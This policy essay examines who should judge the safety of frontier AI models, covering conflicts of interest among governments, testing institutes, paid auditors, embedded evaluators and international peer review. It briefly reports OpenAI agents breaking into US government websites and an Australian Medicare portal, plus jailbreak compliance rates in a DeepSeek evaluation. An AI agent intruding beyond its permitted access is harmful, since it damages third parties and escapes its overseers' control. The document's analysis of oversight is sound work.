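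A government can also want one of its own country's companies to fail. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to stop the military from using its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The case is still in court. Hamilton's warning about paymasters applies to a government that is both a company's customer and its judge.

When a government judges a rival country's models, its interest in revenue, its rivalry with that country and its exposure to the harm all favour failing them. In September 2025 the American government's testing centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The commerce secretary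 presented the report as proof of American superiority and a warning against foreign AI.

The finding may well be right, and it is unusually easy to check because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. An evaluator's stake in the result matters less when the other side can repeat the test, but a Chinese institute that wanted to examine an American model as closely would usually need the developer's permission.

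The United States and China both gain if few other countries can train or use frontier models, because the rest of the world then remains a customer and falls behind militarily. Limits also have a real safety rationale, since criminals could steal any extra copy of a dangerous model. But on this question, Washington and Beijing mostly lack the opposing interests that might otherwise let them check each other's verdicts.

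The American government made a ruling of this kind in June 2026. After reports that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it and the closely related Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's account, notes that nobody had used export controls on frontier models in this way before. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not limit Fable to Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

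The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). One would expect a judge protecting a lead to sort users by nationality, although export-control law also works that way. More important for the rule against judging one's own case, the order also shut out foreign governments' testing institutes, so the people best placed to check the American verdict could not examine the models. A foreigner who objected could try an American court, and Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue.

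### Who judges now?

Several public bodies have some part in judging frontier models, but few of them can decide anything.

| Body | May decide | May only advise on or request |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Which models count as "covered frontier models" | Early access to those models |
| US Commerce Department | Whether foreign nationals may use an American model | Release to Americans |
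| Super Intelligence Force, a US task force | Nothing announced | Companies' deadlines for safety measures |
| CAISSI, the US testing centre | Its own methods and findings | Whether a model is safe enough to release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own methods and findings | Whether a model is safe enough to release |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Whether an AI service may open to the Chinese public | Little, since it can refuse |
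| International network of testing institutes | Its members' shared methods | Everything else |
| UN scientific panel | What its reports say about the evidence | Nothing, since it may not prescribe policy |

In Washington, some of the officials who judge AI risk run agencies that use the models. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other members are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

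Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day. In December it agreed with six companies on dates for carrying out the safety accord they had signed in September. But the pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Clayton's two jobs conflict. He chairs the task force that oversees AI developers, but as director of national intelligence he is also their customer. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a presidential memorandum from June requires him, among others, to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the government's policy on military and intelligence AI. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff. In September, the president wrote online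 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, he treated his leadership and regulatory authority in the same post as sufficient protection against the risks.

The NSA's role raises a subtler problem. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models are "covered". Developers may then give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that this part of it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

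The NSA probably understands hacking better than anyone else in government. It also does a lot of hacking itself, and Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the agency use Mythos against American adversaries. So the agency has little reason to want such models stopped. It benefits if companies build them, hand them over early and keep them from everybody else. Officials could call that caution, but foreigners would still have to wonder how much of it was meant to protect them.

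The scheme has been less voluntary in practice than it sounds. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it could release the model widely only after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licence. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main worry is secrecy, because a president could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's without giving reasons.

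The US government finished its framework for testing AI models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. If the framework were published, developers could read the rules even if they distrusted the government. When the government holds back a model under an unpublished standard, the developer can't show that a rival was treated more favorably, and the government can't easily prove that it was impartial.

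### The testing institutes

The American government's technical testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government for testing. It works through voluntary agreements, including ones that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026), so its access to a model depends on the developer's permission.

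The centre has also had duties that fit poorly with impartial testing. When the Commerce Department reorganised it in 2025, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its duties included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Those duties make it an advocate for American companies abroad. Its tests may still be excellent, but when an American model passes them, a foreign minister would be right to consider that the testers work for the American government.

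The centre has since moved closer to politics. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The White House can still use unpublished findings, but governments elsewhere, such as Kenya's or Australia's, cannot use them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

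Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has a smaller conflict of interest because Britain has no developer to match the largest American ones, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The institute is not a regulator and needs developers' consent to test their models before release. A company that resented its reports could stop sending it models, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Ministers also want the companies' business. In February 2025, on the day they renamed the institute, they announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

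China's government has more control over releases. Every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens, and Lawfare reports that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The developer carries out or commissions the assessment, and officials review it. Much of it concerns whether the model gives politically forbidden answers, and the Chinese government is plainly an interested party on that subject. The rules also cover only models offered to the public in China. Other countries can therefore learn little from a filing number about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. China's nearest counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together universities and research bodies and has no power over developers.

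Institutes and offices of ten governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed a network in 2024, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members compare methods and run tests together, which makes it harder for one of them to pass a model by choosing an easy test. But China is not a member, and the network can't overrule a member or require anyone to provide a model.

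### Why leave it to them?

Supporters of the leading governments can point out that these governments suffer the harm too. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) got into websites of the Commerce Department and the agency that regulates American stock markets. The company didn't notice, and outside researchers found the intrusions. Officials whose systems have been breached have good reason to be strict, and the June order shows that they can be, even when that hurts an American company. The earlier arithmetic limits this argument but doesn't defeat it. The argument is weaker when a larger share of the harm would fall on other countries.

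The leading governments also have the power to compel. Only the American government could have made Anthropic restrict its newest models in 90 minutes. The EU's AI Office can get a model withdrawn from the European market, but it has no such power over a data centre in Texas. However, the power to enforce a verdict doesn't confer the right to reach it. Police officers routinely carry out judgments they had no part in, and the American government could use its export controls to enforce someone else's finding. Its power also doesn't extend to Chinese developers, so a regime that relied on compulsion would need both the American and Chinese governments.

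The slowness of international bodies is the hardest of these points to answer. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and chose the members in February 2026, and the first report was due that July. The American government imposed, relaxed and lifted its controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. A country that waited for an international judge might see several generations of models released in the meantime.

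As with developers, though, the need for speed is a much stronger reason to let a government stop a model than to let it clear one. It also doesn't justify leaving a threshold unpublished, because a government can publish one without waiting for a treaty.

### The reply from outside

Australia's experience shows what other countries object to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health system. According to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Australia was the injured party, but OpenAI decided when to disclose the intrusion, and the US government had the most power over the company. Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, complains that the White House accord later in September turned the companies' self-regulation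 into state policy and that the rest of the world was absent from the meetings that produced it.

On 21 September Australia's prime minister joined other leaders in a statement that Norway and Finland had helped to promote. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, along with the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States or China. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

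The signatories want mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to ensure that countries in every region can get "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The request for evaluation in every region would do the most to uphold the rule, because a country that can test a model itself, or have someone it trusts test it, no longer has to rely on Washington's assessment. The proposed institution is weaker than it looks, because it could call a meeting about a dangerous model but the statement doesn't give it the power to rule on one. By the parity argument, the signatories have as good a claim as the leading powers to take part in the verdict, but nothing in the statement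 obliges anyone to include them.

Other countries aren't disinterested either. The United Arab Emirates and Norway, whose leaders both signed, are among the places where American-backed AI data centres are being built. Many of the others want better access to American models, which gives them a reason not to annoy Washington, while those whose systems have been hacked may be quick to blame. But these interests are mostly smaller than those of the leading powers and would bias judgments in more varied ways, so twenty such countries would make a better panel of judges than the two leading powers.

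In November a further declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), stated that no state, company or international organisation could manage all these risks alone. It proposed that governments, researchers and developers together draw up a common framework for evaluating models. That would widen the group that writes the tests, but developers would still be part of it.

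In *Statement*, a reply to the September call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) wants binding independent oversight instead. He also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States. Such hardware would address a weakness in the other proposals, since a judge who can't see inside either country's data centres has to rely on evidence that an interested government has selected.

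### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest membership of any body judging AI risk so far, and its founding resolution includes fairly strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. Its forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

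Under these rules, neither leading power could fill the panel with its own citizens, whereas each can do so with its national bodies in Washington or Beijing. But disclosure is a milder remedy than recusal. Readers learn that a member has worked for a developer, but disclosure alone doesn't remove that member from a discussion of the developer's models.

The panel's mandate limits it more than its membership does. It reviews existing research, and its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. It can't demand access to a model, certify one or settle a dispute between states. Military AI is outside its scope, so it can't examine the use that gives the leading governments some of their strongest reasons to be partial.

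The United States opposed even this limited AI panel. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against the panel's members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. China voted in favour, but it risked little by doing so because the panel has no power to inspect Chinese laboratories.

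## Does hiring an outside auditor end self-certification?

Developers and leading governments both have a large stake in whether a frontier model passes its tests. An outside auditor, which checks the developer's safety claims, may have a much smaller stake, and six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. But an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Economists have measured how strong this incentive can be at factories in western India.

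### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could choose a different one next time. The rules looked strict on paper. The state's pollution board recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence.

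In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although the required measurements cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors presumably skipped them. Engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the new system's readings. In the second year, the auditors whose figures best matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

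Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, 59 percent of their readings were over the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5 percent under the new system.

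Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. They were less likely to report that a factory met the limits when the researchers had assigned them to it than when the factory had hired them, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the difference.

The factories with honest auditors then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that figure, which falls to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest readings. On one common measure of organic waste in water, factories that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would bring that to about 148, still far over the limit, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The dirtiest factories made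 most of the cuts, probably because the pollution board kept its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. They doubt some of the changes would work alone, because a factory that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee.

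### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues found that the same audit firms reported differently when someone other than the audited plant chose and paid them. They warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but this finding does not depend on anything specific to pollution. An AI evaluator in California may want to be rehired as much as an auditor in Gujarat does. Gujarat already licensed and rotated its auditors, two popular remedies, and this had not prevented the false reports.

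Back-checks are harder to transfer. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two teams that test whether a model can help someone make a virus may disagree because one of them pushed the model harder. Paying AI auditors to match a second team would be risky, since both could match by doing equally little. Repeating some tests would still help, and Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). (Hugging Face runs a website for sharing AI models.)

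The number of tests a second team should repeat depends on how many results affect the verdict. If an auditor skews ten results and a second team repeats each test with a probability of 20 percent, the chance that it repeats at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If the auditor needs to skew only one result, the chance is 20 percent. The verdict on a frontier model often depends on one or two tests, so a second team would need to repeat all of those.

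Random assignment also works best when there are many auditors to assign. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment, whereas only a handful of organisations can properly assess a frontier model. An evaluator who expects to be assigned the same developer again next year has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

The most important difference is that Gujarat's pollution board read the audits and could punish factories. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the factories had lost their electricity or water for breaking the rules. The European Commission could act on a damning audit of an AI model in a similar way, but American companies' pledges give no one that power. Without that power, honest auditors might accurately record risks that a developer keeps taking.

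### Six tests of independence

Gujarat's old system failed on some aspects of independence and did fairly well on others. The factory picked its auditor, paid the fee and could drop the auditor later. But the court's scheme fixed what auditors had to measure, a factory that submitted no audit risked closure, and the report went to the pollution board. The false reports show that a scheme can get half of this right and still fail. For an AI auditor, six tests cover the main points:

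1. Who picks the auditor? A developer that picks can choose one with a reputation for leniency and never has to ask for a favour.
2. Who pays? The answer should include any other business between the two, and payment in kind such as free use of models.
3. Who sets the scope? Auditors whom a company hires to look at hacking may never examine its models' help with biological weapons.
4. Who controls access? Auditors can judge only the models, records and people they get to see.
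5. Who may redact or delay the report? A warning that comes out after a model's release is too late to stop it.
6. Who can dismiss the auditor? Anyone who can end the work can punish a critical report.

Whether the audited party can dismiss the auditor probably matters more than whether it pays the auditor, although people worry most about pay. Governments pay judges, yet in countries with secure courts judges regularly rule against the government, because it can't dismiss them or cut their salaries for doing so. Boeing's certifying engineers were legally independent but lacked that protection.

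### How much can an auditor vouch for?

An independent auditor may still have seen very little. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. At level 3, they take still less on trust, and at level 4, they can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the result.

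Suppose a developer claims that a model it uses only in-house cannot reach the internet. At level 1, auditors might test the model in a setting the developer has prepared. At level 2, they might also read the internal incident log and interview the engineers. At level 4, they could rule out that the developer had hidden a second log or a different model. Nobody can yet audit at level 3 or 4, and the paper recommends research to make such audits possible.

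In January 2026 the paper rated the best existing practice at level 1. Most outside assessments used only public information and products. Developers that admitted outsiders usually drew up a separate contract each time, seldom published its terms, and had a lot of influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR's work inside Anthropic that autumn fell far short of level 4, but it probably went beyond level 1, because METR's staff saw a great deal of unpublished material and studied the company's research as a whole.

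Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies for the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. Developers and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving from one to the other. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also think it is urgent to find other ways to pay auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation under standards approved by the government.

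They model this nonprofit on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002, but those companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but the requirement was not adopted.

Judging by Gujarat, disclosure would add little, because everybody there already knew who paid the auditors. A strong body overseeing the auditors could do more. Gujarat's pollution board could strike off dishonest auditors, but its officials thought the reports were useless and barely checked them. If an oversight body repeated a share of the tests, dishonest auditors would have to worry about being caught as well as about losing clients.

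Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. These three evaluators would gain work or influence if developers took its advice, but they would also come under closer supervision.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of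 the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

The outside auditor examines controls that the company designed. Suppose a company's alarm goes off when a model correctly answers 90 percent of a set of dangerous biology questions. The auditor can confirm that the alarm works at 90 percent without asking whether it should go off at 60. Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of telephone companies and broadcasters, objects more generally in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

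The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

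The promise about the board is the weakest, because each company only "will aim to have" the committee meet and review its compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, companies must also hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. A good auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but the company would be free to ignore the advice.

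If an auditor reports that a company's controls don't work, the directors are supposed to make sure the company fixes them. None of the four layers requires the company to delay a release or tell the public. The auditor takes over part of the testing, but the company still sets the threshold and decides whether its model is safe enough.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said companies earn trust through safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

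The accord has more merit than these remarks suggest. It applies to companies that had done less than others. Neither Nvidia nor Musk's company took part in an exercise that METR ran with four developers in the spring. The accord also lets the outside auditor report directly to independent directors. A similar arrangement might have helped Boeing's engineers, whose warnings managers ignored. Directors who have received a written warning will also find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident.

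But directors owe their loyalty to the company, and foreign governments cannot learn what the directors heard. The accord therefore gives outsiders little more reason than before to accept a company's decisions.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. The question is still a good one, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor that had never tested a frontier model.

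### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic went further than the accord on access. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

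Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories the two agreed on beforehand, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. Another term gives METR some protection by letting it say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

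METR is unusually independent, financially, of the companies it assesses. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. It is funded by donations and refuses any made or directed by employees of frontier developers, so Anthropic can't cut METR's budget after a harsh report.

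It could still cut METR's access, which may be nearly as valuable. An evaluator that can no longer see the newest models will struggle to attract staff, donors or attention. METR can assess a few models without a company's permission because anyone can download them. In 2025 it assessed Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. But it needs an invitation to assess a closed model such as Claude.

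Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't really independent and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to stand aside.

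Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and the ban on vetoes addresses part of the complaint. The point about revocation still stands, because METR's staff are inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants them there, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners, who work for the regulator and have a legal right to be there. The social ties matter too, although a strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. METR's disclosure lets readers judge the ties, but an outside body would be a better judge of when a friendship is too close.

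The right to redact has mattered more as METR's findings have become more sensitive. In the spring exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with noted exceptions, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But in November, when the information was more valuable, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

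Accenture, Anthropic's other main evaluator, does much worse on the payment test. In September, Anthropic said that the large consulting firm would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, test safeguards and assess alignment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

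Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but said neither source existed yet. A month later it wrote that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture may meet the equity condition, but it has a great deal of other business with Anthropic to protect.

Even a firm as large as Accenture can face pressure to keep a client, because the pressure falls mostly on the partners and staff whose careers depend on that client. Enron supplied well under 1 percent of Arthur Andersen's revenue when Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts.

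The six signatories could afford a pooled fund. Each could pay in according to its size, and someone else could assign the auditors. That would be close to the system that worked in Gujarat, and Anthropic could propose it to the other five at one of the regular meetings the accord already calls for.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four "embedded assessors", which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has held a small stake in it since 2025. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

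The six tests give fairly similar results for the accord, METR's place at Anthropic and OpenAI's assessors:

| Test | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks? | Each company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Presumably each company | METR's donors, with free access from Anthropic | METR takes no fee |
| Who sets the scope? | Each company, through the controls it designs | Largely METR | OpenAI and each assessor together |
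| Who controls access? | Each company | Anthropic, which gives METR roughly what its own risk staff have | OpenAI, within the agreed scope |
| Who may redact or delay? | Each company, since the auditor reports to its board | Anthropic may redact in set categories but has no veto | OpenAI may redact, and may request a delay |
| Who can dismiss? | Presumably each company | Anthropic, by ending access | OpenAI, by ending access |

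In all three cases, the developer picks the auditor and can end the work. METR's donor funding removes one large source of pressure, which is an improvement on Gujarat's old system, but donors can't restore METR's access after a developer ends it.

Having four assessors gives OpenAI somewhat less control than having one. If it dropped an assessor after a harsh report, the other three would notice and could say so, or they might conclude that harsh reports are unwise. Which they do probably depends on whether the assessors have agreed beforehand to defend each other.

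### Three dismissals

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026, about five weeks before it announced the assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

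Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. METR had assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in partnership with the company in June. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and decided the penalty. The company may have had good grounds for its decision. A developer has to protect secrets that would help a thief or a competitor, and an employee can reveal them while talking to a respectable evaluator.

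Even so, an OpenAI researcher who reads about the case will probably be more careful around METR's staff, and may not mention an odd result that nobody has written up yet. Assessors can't ask for a document they don't know exists. OpenAI could reduce this damage by setting written rules with its assessors for what employees may tell them, and by letting someone outside the company decide whether an employee has broken those rules.

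## Can states judge one another by peer review?

A developer can usually choose its auditor and end the audit when it likes. A government that submits to peer review, also called mutual evaluation, gives up much of that freedom, because officials from other states examine it and the group decides when to do so. The most developed system of this kind covers money laundering, and a former insider wants something similar for AI.

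### How the Financial Action Task Force examines a country

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its forty recommendations are the international standard against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. One of them is that banks should find out who their customers are. The FATF has 40 members, including the United States and China, and regional bodies apply its standard to most other countries.

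An evaluation produces 51 ratings. Forty measure whether the country has the laws and agencies that each recommendation calls for, on a scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The other eleven measure results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers, on a scale from "high" to "low". A country with excellent laws that nobody enforces will still do well on the first forty.

The procedures in FATF (2022), which members have since amended, set out the steps:

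1. The FATF's president confirms a team of five or six experts, drawn mainly from other members. They include at least one lawyer, one financial specialist and one person from law enforcement, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.
2. The country sends the team its laws, statistics and other evidence. It has to show that it complies, so gaps in the evidence count against it.
3. The team visits for nine or ten days of meetings. It can talk to banks and other private firms without a government official in the room.
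4. The team drafts a report with ratings. The country comments on two drafts, and reviewers from other countries check the second for quality and consistency, but the team decides what to change.
5. All members receive the report six weeks before the plenary, the meeting at which they adopt it. The plenary spends three or four hours on a short list of disputed points.
6. The plenary can order changes to the text, but only by consensus.

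The country under review makes an opening statement and can argue its case, but it can't block the text alone. Lewis (2025), in *Why the US will not pull out of FATF*, explains that the FATF defines consensus only as not requiring unanimity. Lewis, who became the organisation's executive secretary in 2015, says that the plenary often changes only one or two of the 51 ratings. A country with several determined allies might still delay a report, since nobody has set how many objections are enough to prevent consensus.

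Countries with enough bad ratings enter a process that leads to public listing, normally about 18 months later. The "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses under the FATF's monitoring. The "black list" names those the FATF considers most dangerous, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Lewis says members have had to decide to list only three countries, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. About eighty others went on the list more or less automatically because of their ratings.

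Before an automatic listing, members decide only whether the country has improved enough to avoid it. That decision also takes consensus, and Lewis says a handful of members nearly always object. If members can't agree, the FATF lists the country, so requiring consensus makes it stricter here. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, deadlock means no action, so a veto protects the country that uses it.

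### How political is it?

Lewis concludes that politics can hardly affect the results. He has reasons to judge the FATF generously, since he used to run its secretariat and now advises governments and companies on money laundering at the consultancy Kroll. Some governments think politics can affect the results. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list, and Pakistan is one of the three countries on which FATF members had to decide.

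Even if assessors are scrupulous, members still decide which ratings lead to listing. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest rating on four of the forty recommendations, including the one on finding out who really owns a company. The United States avoided listing because the decision depends mostly on the number of bad ratings, and four are too few. A rule that a single very serious weakness leads to listing would have been much harder on large financial centres.

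Someone with a stake in an evaluation can also end up in charge of the FATF. Lewis is British, and he recalls that his own staff excluded him from Britain's last evaluation, which he thinks was right. The same problem will soon arise at a higher level, because Britain took over the presidency in July 2026 for two years. *Opening the Door*, from the London security institute RUSI, looks ahead to Britain's next evaluation in 2027, which falls within that term. The president normally confirms the assessors and is consulted on which points the members will debate, but somebody else should do both for the British report.

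### What listing costs a country

The FATF can't fine anyone. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) note that it has no formal legal authority to make countries change their policies, and that listing hurts a country because foreign investors and banks pull back. A New York bank that handles payments for a bank in a listed country has to make more checks and runs a greater risk of trouble with its own regulators, so it may drop the client.

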